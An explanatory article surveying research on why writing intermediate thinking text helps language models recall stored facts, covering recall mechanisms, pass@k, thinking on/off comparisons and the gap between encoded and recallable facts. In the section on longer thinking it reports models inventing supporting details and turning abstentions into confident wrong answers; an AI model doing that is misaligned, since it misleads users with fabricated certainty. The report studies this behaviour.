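# Why writing intermediate text helps a language model recall facts it cannot state directly

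## What happens when a model answers a factual question

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. In the process it learns facts, such as capitals, birth dates and who wrote which book. The facts it can produce from its trained weights alone, without a search tool or document, are its parametric knowledge. Models often get a simple factual question wrong when they must answer immediately but right when they first write some other text, even though the question requires no step-by-step reasoning.

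In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, what year the American chemist and refrigeration engineer Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 when it responded directly, but 2018 when it wrote a passage first. The Hall of Fame's page *Mary Engle Pennington* gives the year as 2018. Text that a model generates before its final answer is usually called thinking, and the text from a single run is called a trace.

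This is odd, because the model has nothing to derive. As Gekhman and Herzig (2026) put it in *Thinking to recall*, a model either has such a fact in its weights or it doesn't. If the year is missing, writing more text should not supply it, except by a lucky guess, and if the year is there, it is hard to see why the direct answer missed it. The trace makes this more puzzling, since it only restated the question and planned a web search the model could not run. Meaningless filler of about the same length also led to 2018. One question proves little, because 2018 and 2019 are neighbouring guesses and a model's answers can vary between runs. The case is useful as an illustration, but evidence for the effect has to come from large sets of questions.

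Earlier work gave good reason to expect that thinking would not help a model answer the Pennington question, which takes only one step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt includes a few worked examples, each with a question, intermediate steps and an answer, and the model then writes its own steps for a new question. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but on a set of one-step problems the change was negative or very small. The natural reading is that intermediate text helps by breaking a long problem into short ones, so it should not help with a problem that is already a single step.

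### From the question to the first word of the answer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which work on tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. One tokenizer splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers.

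Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position in the text take in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward part, usually abbreviated MLP, then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

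where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each part adds. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling is why the same question can get different answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had models answer each question 100 times and found that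 more frequent answers were more likely to be right.

A model produces the first token of a direct answer in a single pass over the question, using the same number of layers whether the fact is famous or obscure. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the Pennington question, the vectors at her name therefore cannot contain information from the words "inducted into", which come later. When the model writes other text before answering, each new token adds a position that is processed through all the layers, and every later position can attend to it. This changes both how much computation precedes the answer and what text the answer can draw on. Most of the experimental work on the effect is an attempt to separate these two changes.

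### Looking up the fact

Most later work on how a model processes a factual question during that single pass starts from the account by Geva and colleagues. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 statements each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute the model should produce.

Their main method was to block the last position from attending to chosen earlier words, over a window of several layers, and measure how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information from the subject does.

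The subject's vector changes a great deal as it passes through the model's layers. This change can be tracked by converting the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary words at each layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore load many facts about the subject into its vector, regardless of which one the question asks for.

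In the last step, the model selects the attribute the question asks for. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 cases, the researchers found a layer where the top-ranked word that attention delivered to the last position was the model's eventual answer. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so selecting it is a substantial step in itself. On this account, a model that handles the Pennington question would first add information about chemistry, refrigeration, food and various dates to the vector for her name, while the request for an induction year moved to the last position. It would then select one year from that information.

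Later research keeps this outline but complicates most of its details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the canonical picture but lists refinements, including evidence that several mechanisms contribute to the same answer and that their effects add up. Where a model stores facts also depends on its design. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play the key role in GPT-style models, whereas Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

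In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first copied the vectors at the name from a given layer into all the higher layers. On average, the name needed no further processing after layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and after layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then searched for a minimal set of layers among those early layers. They let only the chosen layers process Merkel's name, and for the others they substituted values from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers they had left out.

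Recalling most facts took more than one layer. The minimal route had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial conversion of tokens to vectors, and it skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of LLaMA's cases and 78.6% of Qwen's. When the researchers extended the search into deeper layers, they found a second working route for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The second routes were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic.

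The researchers saw the second routes only when they intervened on the model, and they say it is unclear whether a model ever uses these routes in an ordinary run. The experiment therefore doesn't show that, in the Pennington case, one route fails in the direct answer and thinking opens another. Both this study and the one from 2023 also kept only prompts that the model already answered correctly, so neither traced what happens when recall fails.

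Separating the request for a fact from the fact itself gives some indication of where recall might fail. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent a country is in. They compared the model's vectors at the end of the question for pairs of countries, such as Kenya and China, and isolated a component that marks which country the question names but carries little measurable information about continents. Switching this component from one country's side to the other's changed both the continent information formed in later layers and the answer. The component was readable well before it had these effects, so a request can be present in the model's vectors before it influences the answer. Gemma showed a partly similar pattern, but Llama had no sustained stretch of layers where the request had this influence. Still, if request and content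 are separable, a model can have the content in its weights and fail to recall it.

### Testing what a model can recall

To study recall, researchers have to stop the model from looking things up. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave models only the question. They called this closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. Larger models scored higher. On one quiz benchmark, a version of Google's T5 model with 220 million weights scored 29.1, and one with 11 billion scored 50.1. Grading errors can make some answers look like failures of memory. The researchers checked by hand 150 answers to another benchmark that the automatic scorer had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. Others were worded differently from the reference answer, or were correct but missing from the reference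 list.

Questions also differ in how many facts they need. A single-hop question needs one stored fact, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. A multi-hop question combines several. To find the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, a model needs two birth dates and a subtraction, unless the gap itself appeared in its training data. The old explanation of why thinking helps, that it splits a problem into steps, works for multi-hop questions but doesn't explain why thinking would help with single-hop questions, which have no steps to split.

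The other requirement is a fair comparison between answering with thinking and answering without it. Many recent models have a built-in mode that produces a trace without worked examples in the prompt, and users of hybrid models can switch this mode on or off with a control token or an instruction. Gekhman and colleagues used three hybrid models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. The weights, and therefore the stored facts, are identical in both settings, so any difference in the answers must arise while the model is answering. This comparison is much fairer than one between two separately trained models, although training may have given the model more practice in one mode than in the other.

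Four sets of questions recur in this research:

- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, contains about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, along with supporting documents that closed-book tests leave out.
- EntityQuestions, which Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built to test document search, fills templates such as "Where was [E] born?" with facts from 24 relations in the public database Wikidata.
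- SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer.
- SimpleQA Verified, from Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, is a selection of 1,000 of these questions, with near-duplicates removed and faulty reference answers dropped or corrected.

TriviaQA, EntityQuestions and SimpleQA Verified are not equally good for testing simple factual recall. TriviaQA is too easy for recent models, and its questions often contain several clues. EntityQuestions has the plainest wording, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from a misread question. Gekhman and colleagues used 1,000 of its questions, from four relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a given book. SimpleQA Verified is more realistic, but 3.7% of its questions are labeled as requiring reasoning and 7.3%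 as multi-step, which leaves 903 of the 1,000 as single-hop.

Both versions of SimpleQA also favour hard questions by design. The original includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong, and Haas and colleagues later discarded questions that all of the leading models they checked could answer. Both versions therefore contain many facts near the limit of what models can recall. This makes them useful for detecting an effect of thinking, but probably a poor guide to how large the effect is on the questions people ordinarily ask.

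## How much thinking adds on simple facts, and when it adds nothing

The simplest way to measure the effect of thinking is to ask a model each question once with thinking on and once with it off, then compare accuracy, the share of right answers. But the same gain in accuracy can reflect different effects on recall. For example, thinking might raise the share of answers that name the right year by 40 percentage points. If the share rises from 40% to 80%, thinking has made the model more reliable on a fact it could already produce. If it rises from 0% to 40%, thinking has brought out a fact that repeating the direct question would not have.

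Researchers tell these cases apart by sampling many answers to each question and computing pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy.

### Counting over many answers

Sampling exactly k answers and checking whether any is right would give a noisy result. The usual method is to sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one correct answer:

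$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick only wrong ones. If 5 of 100 answers are correct and k is 10, the fraction is about 0.58 and pass@10 is about 0.42. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.40 here and is too low on average, while the estimator above is unbiased. When k equals n, a question scores 1 if any answer was right and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a set of questions, pass@100 from 100 samples is therefore the share of questions the model got right at least once.

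Researchers treat pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can recall, since a fact that doesn't turn up in 100 attempts is, for most purposes, one the model can't recall. According to Gekhman and colleagues, studies in mathematics and coding have mostly found that models trained to reason beat their base models at small k but lose the advantage at large k. This pattern suggests that the training raised the probability of answers the base models could already produce.

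A large k, such as 100 attempts, also rewards guessing. In SimpleQA Verified, compiled by Haas and colleagues, 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are numbers. A model that knows only the right half-century and picks a year at random is right once in 50 tries on average, so it has an 87% chance of at least one correct answer in 100. If it picks from 500 years, the chance is still 18%. Luck also affects single answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) scored 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The last tier contains facts beyond Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model. The median model still got about 8% of this tier right and the best got 22% to 28%, which Li attributes partly to lucky or half-informed guesses.

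Guessing alone doesn't create a gap between thinking on and thinking off, because both settings get the same number of tries. Guessing could create a gap if thinking makes the guesses more varied, with each trace leading to a different candidate, or narrows them to a more plausible range.

### Three models with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question with and without thinking, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. Thinking raised pass@k for all three of their models on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The EntityQuestions result is the best evidence against guessing as the explanation, because those questions ask for a book's author, a person's spouse, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer, and a random name would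 rarely be right even in 100 tries.

The gain also appears in single answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified and 45.7% of EntityQuestions correctly when responding directly, and 27.9% and 56.9% with thinking. The figures with thinking leave out 25 and 39 questions, but counting them as wrong would still give 27.2% and 54.7%.

Differences in sampling settings weaken the Qwen3-32B result. The researchers used the same settings in both modes for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but for Qwen they followed the developer's recommendations, which differ between modes. With thinking on, Qwen sampled each token from the most probable options that together make up 95% of the probability. With thinking off, the cutoff was 80%, which can exclude an unlikely right answer however many times the model tries. This may account for some of the near-doubling at large k. However, the temperature was slightly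 higher with thinking off, and a higher temperature makes sampling more random, which would have had the opposite effect.

To sum up each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues defined a measure of effectiveness, Ω:

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\,g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}, \qquad g_k = \frac{P_k - Q_k}{Q_k}$$

Here $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are pass@k with and without thinking. For each k up to N = 100, $g_k$ is the gain from thinking as a fraction of the score without it, and Ω is the average of these fractions, weighted by k. Values of k above 50 have about three quarters of the weight, so Ω mostly reflects whether thinking helps the model recall an answer at least once in many attempts. If thinking raised pass@k by a fifth at every k, Ω would be 20%.

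Ω was larger for weaker models, and larger on SimpleQA Verified than on EntityQuestions. The researchers suggest that thinking helps weaker models more because they hold more facts they can't recall directly. That may be right, but part of the pattern arises because the same rise in percentage points is a larger relative gain when accuracy starts lower. A rise from 10% to 15% is a 50% gain, while a rise from 50% to 55% is only a 10% gain. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives accuracy figures for two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On SimpleQA Verified, the smaller model, Flash, went from 23.1% without thinking to 34.1% at maximum effort, and the larger one, Pro, went from 45.0% to 57.9%. Flash gained more in relative terms (48% against 29%), but Pro gained more in percentage points (12.9 against 11.0).

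### Comparisons of single answers

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared three open models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. To get direct answers, they forced the models to produce an empty reasoning trace. A separate model then extracted one answer from each reply, so listing several guesses would not help.

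Thinking raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions. Olmo-3-7B-Think gained almost as much, rising from 41.4% to 55.1% and from 23.1% to 28.0%. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, gained less than one point on either set. Gekhman and colleagues found that weaker models benefit more, but that pattern evidently doesn't extend to very small ones.

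The models could write better traces than the ones that produced these gains. When Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, recall rose by a further 0.8 points on average, while mathematics scores fell for three of the four models they tried. They suggest that reinforcement learning had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics, but not about their own stored facts.

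*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports results for six models, with and without thinking, on 800 SimpleQA questions. For the runs with thinking, the researchers chose a small budget or low effort where the model had such a setting. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined over 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

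| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Questions attempted, off → on | Share of attempts correct, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 44.6% → 56.3% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 97.4% → 62.7% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 41.7% → 70.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 60.5% → 72.2% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 33.3% | 5% → 10% |
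| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 52.6% → 36.5% | 8% → 9% |

Accuracy counts "I don't know" as wrong, so a model can score higher just by attempting more questions. After thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted far more questions and got about the same share of its attempts right. Attempting more questions could explain nearly all of its gain. But a model that abstains when unsure should do worse on the questions it used to skip, and Gemini did not, so thinking may also have improved its recall.

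GPT-5 is a clearer case because, with thinking, its right answers doubled while its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9% of all questions. Wrong answers could not have fallen if thinking had only turned abstentions into attempts. Some of the improvement may still come from better judgment about which answers to trust. When answering directly, GPT-5 may have declined some questions it could have got right.

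The Qwen models show the opposite distortion. Qwen3-8B looks slightly worse with thinking, but it lost only about four right answers out of 800 questions. It also attempted fewer than half as many questions as it did without thinking, and gave far fewer wrong answers. Still, thinking did not help it recall many new facts.

Abstention lowers single-answer accuracy much more than it lowers results at large k, because a model that abstains in 90 of 100 samples still has ten chances to produce the fact. Lucky guesses mainly distort results at large k. Gekhman and colleagues found gains on both measures, which is hard to explain by either distortion alone.

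Li's comparison is the broadest and found the smallest average gain. Across 30 pairs of models tested with and without thinking, thinking helped in 18 and raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. Individual changes ranged from −11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes the losses largely to models refusing more often when they think. Refusals can change scores this much. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's questions and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, a decline Li thinks reflects refusal policy more than lost knowledge.

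Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 0.7 points in Li's test and by 21.3 points in Zhao and colleagues' test. Li averaged the score over all seven tiers, including easy ones where a strong model has almost nothing left to gain. Zhao and colleagues used a set of hard questions and a prompt that led GPT-5 to leave more than half of them unanswered when thinking was off. A figure for the effect of thinking on factual recall therefore means little without the questions and the prompt that produced it.

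### Whether thinking off is a fair baseline

A model that has learned to think before it answers may do badly without a trace because it has had little practice at answering directly, which would make the gain from thinking look too large. Ma and Hewitt's method could have this problem, because empty traces may have been rare or absent in the model's training. With an empty trace, GPT-OSS-20B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 80.9% to 25.9%. Mathematics needs intermediate steps, so the score would probably have fallen anyway, and we can't tell from this drop how much of the TriviaQA gap comes from the unfamiliar format. The problem is smaller for Gekhman and colleagues' hybrid models, which have a built-in way to turn thinking off. They also checked for it by keeping thinking mode on and replacing the trace with meaningless text, and found that a long filler helped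 more than a short one.

Comparing scores with thinking on and off can also understate what thinking adds, because a model may still reason in its visible reply when thinking is off. This is presumably why the small R1 model did as well on MATH with an empty trace (65.5%) as with a full one (64.9%). *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. If a model does this on factual questions, its "off" score already includes some thinking.

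It is less clear how often models write more than a bare answer to simple factual questions when thinking is off, because Lei and colleagues' open-ended questions were all mathematics. Their closest test to factual recall was the humanities part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer there 95.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 1.7% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues' "off" results for Qwen3-32B are therefore probably close to true direct answers, although questions without answer options may invite more explanation. It is more doubtful that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 23.1% on SimpleQA Verified measures direct answering.

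Telling a model not to reason doesn't always stop it. On the open-ended mathematics problems, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Measuring direct recall therefore requires reading the replies, or at least checking their length, rather than relying on the thinking switch.

### Simple questions and complex ones

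If thinking helped only by breaking a question into steps, multi-step questions should gain more from it than simple ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA Verified. They counted questions labeled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning as complex, and compared Ω on these with Ω on the 903 simple questions. They found no sign that the complex questions gained more. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the 95% confidence interval for complex questions included zero.

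This is weak evidence that complexity makes no difference. There were only 97 complex questions, so their confidence interval is roughly three times as wide as the one for simple questions, other things being equal, and a fairly large difference could go unnoticed. The two groups of questions also cover different facts, and the researchers point out that a proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question.

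Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that thinking does add more when questions are complex enough. They also ran their six models on FRAMES, where answering a question often requires chaining several facts, as in asking which Pink Floyd album came out the year Picasso died. Five of the six models gained more from thinking on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 15.9 points on FRAMES and 9.8 on SimpleQA, while Qwen3-8B gained 8.7 points on FRAMES and nothing on SimpleQA. GPT-5 gained 50.3 points on FRAMES, though it had left 75% of the questions unanswered with thinking off. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which gained less than three points on each set.

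Only the result for simple questions holds up in Gekhman and colleagues' comparison. Thinking helped on 903 questions with nothing to break down, so decomposition cannot be the whole explanation, though it may add a further benefit on questions with several steps.

### Longer thinking

A short trace seems to bring most of the benefit. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's traces on TriviaQA averaged only 94 tokens. They averaged 41 tokens when the model got the answer right and 174 when it got it wrong, probably because it keeps writing when it can't recall the fact.

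Zhao and colleagues tested longer thinking on 14 models. They raised the effort setting or token budget on models that had one, and for other open models they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. Accuracy mostly stayed flat. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly three times as much thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smaller budget had often cut off their thinking before it was finished. Raising the budget further to 2,048 tokens did not improve accuracy.

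Wrong answers, which the researchers call hallucinations, changed more. Between low and high effort on SimpleQA, their share of all questions rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Longer thinking reduced errors in a few models, mostly because they declined more questions. Of the wrong answers that Grok-3 mini no longer gave at higher effort, 93% became "I don't know" and only 7% became correct.

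The traces suggest how extra thinking turns an abstention into an error. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B invented supporting details as it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They add that wrong final answers first appear 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. This difference means less than it seems to, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, and 17% of one is more tokens than 46% of a low-effort trace.

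Taking many answers and keeping the most common one also helped little. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained four points on SimpleQA and most other models gained almost nothing, though all of them made fewer errors. Pass@k can be high even when voting helps little, because a right answer that appears in 3 of 100 samples counts fully towards pass@100 but will almost never win the vote.

Newer models don't all level off so early. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.2 points on SimpleQA Verified from thinking at high effort, and another 11.7 at maximum effort. Since these are plain accuracy scores, part of the jump could come from the model abstaining less. Among the strongest models of late 2026, the top settings score close together. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy on the company's own factual benchmark at maximum effort and 66% at the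 "xhigh" setting. This comparison doesn't measure the gap between thinking and a direct answer, because the model thinks in both settings.

### The limit set by the weights

Whether thinking helps also depends on how obscure the fact is. In Li's tests, thinking helped most on medium-hard facts and didn't help on the most obscure ones. Li concludes that thinking helps a model retrieve knowledge but doesn't create any.

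Zhao and colleagues state the same limit mathematically. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final reply. Without a search tool, the right answer can influence the reply only through what training left in the model. It follows that

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing narrows down another. No amount of thinking can make the reply more informative about the answer than the weights are. If there are $m$ equally likely candidates, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

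$$\Pr[\hat{R} \ne A \mid c] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

If a founding year could be any of 500 and the weights contain no information about it, the model must be wrong at least 89% of the time, however long it thinks. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.8% of the time. If the weights hold four bits of information, enough to narrow 500 years to about 31, the minimum error rate drops to 44%.

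An experiment with hard research questions is consistent with this. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't determine how close a direct answer comes to it. GPT-5's doubled score on SimpleQA and its flat accuracy at higher effort are both compatible with the inequality if direct answers recover much less than the weights store and a few hundred tokens of thinking recover most of the rest.

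## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Accuracy scores don't show how much knowledge direct answers miss, because a model can get a question wrong even when the fact is stored in its weights. If a model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester (Oasis), it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compares the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. Its test separates the two using only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

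### Encoded facts and known facts

The test starts from a text that the model probably saw in training. For example, according to Wikipedia, the Scottish band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money is the subject of this fact because it comes first in the text, and Paterson is the object. A direct question asks for the object ("Who was the bassist in Love and Money?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which band did Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?").

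The model answers each question $q$ eight times, and a second language model marks the answers. The question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Answers that are only partly right, or that fail to address the question, don't count either way.

A model encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one task in a set $E_f$:

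$$\exists\, q \in E_f:\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Both tasks in this set give the model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a direct question that follows the text. Calderon and colleagues included the question because chat models may continue a sentence plausibly without mentioning the bassist.

A model knows the fact if it passes every question in a second set, $Q_f$:

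$$\forall\, q \in Q_f:\; g(q) > 0.5$$

These are two direct and two reverse questions, asked without the passage. One of each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other is phrased as a person might ask it. The definitions deliberately differ because one success under favourable conditions is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, but the fact should count as known only if the model can give it whatever the wording or direction of the question.

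The researchers always measure encoding with thinking off. With thinking on, a model might work out or guess the bassist from other facts, and a correct answer would no longer show that it had stored this one. They measure knowledge in both modes. The combinations give five profiles, which the Love and Money fact can illustrate:

- Direct recall: the model completes the passage with Paterson's name and answers all four questions without thinking.
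- Recall with thinking: it completes the passage but misses, say, the reverse questions unless it thinks first.
- Recall failure: it completes the passage but misses at least one question even with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the passage, but with thinking it answers all four questions, perhaps by an educated guess.
- Encoding failure: it can't complete the passage and doesn't know the fact in either mode.

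The label "recall failure" is narrow here because it excludes facts that a model encodes but can produce only with thinking, even though direct recall fails for those too. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, and the researchers left these out as probable noise.

### What 13 models store and recall

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to WikiProfile, their set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions each. Six are the encoding and knowledge questions, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to build the set from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 articles. The model selected names, dates and other items that the preceding text shouldn't give away, wrote the questions, and used Google Search to discard questions with more than one right answer. The researchers then ran 13 models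 with and without thinking, which produced over four million graded answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
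| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but the share of all facts that they encode and fail to recall directly is 24% for Gemini 3 Flash, 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. The paper's introduction gives a range of 25–33%, but the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 support the 26–34% in its results and in a later summary, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026). With thinking on, each of the three models still fails to recall 11% to 12% of the facts despite encoding them.

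Larger models store more facts, but they also store more that they fail to recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. In Gemini 3 Pro, recall failures make up 87% of the facts it fails to state in either mode.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because passing one of two tasks is easier than passing all four. Suppose a model had an independent 92% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage. It would count as encoding 99% of facts and knowing only 72%, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's result, even though the passage made no difference. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the problem, but the strict standard still clearly matters. Without thinking,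 GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. On direct questions alone, it would therefore miss about 17% of the facts it encodes, about half the 35% it misses under the full definition.

The 0.5 threshold matters less. Encoding stayed close to complete in the strongest models when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.99.

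### Whether completing a passage shows that a fact is stored

A passage can reveal an answer without containing it. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested older fill-in-the-blank models with passages that contained the answer. The passages still helped a great deal after the researchers masked the answer, mainly where a model could reconstruct it from the remaining text. WikiProfile's filters remove the obvious cases, such as a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg and leaves the country blank. But one filter's instructions accept a passage about a stadium in Athens that, after refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics, even though a model could easily guess that ending.

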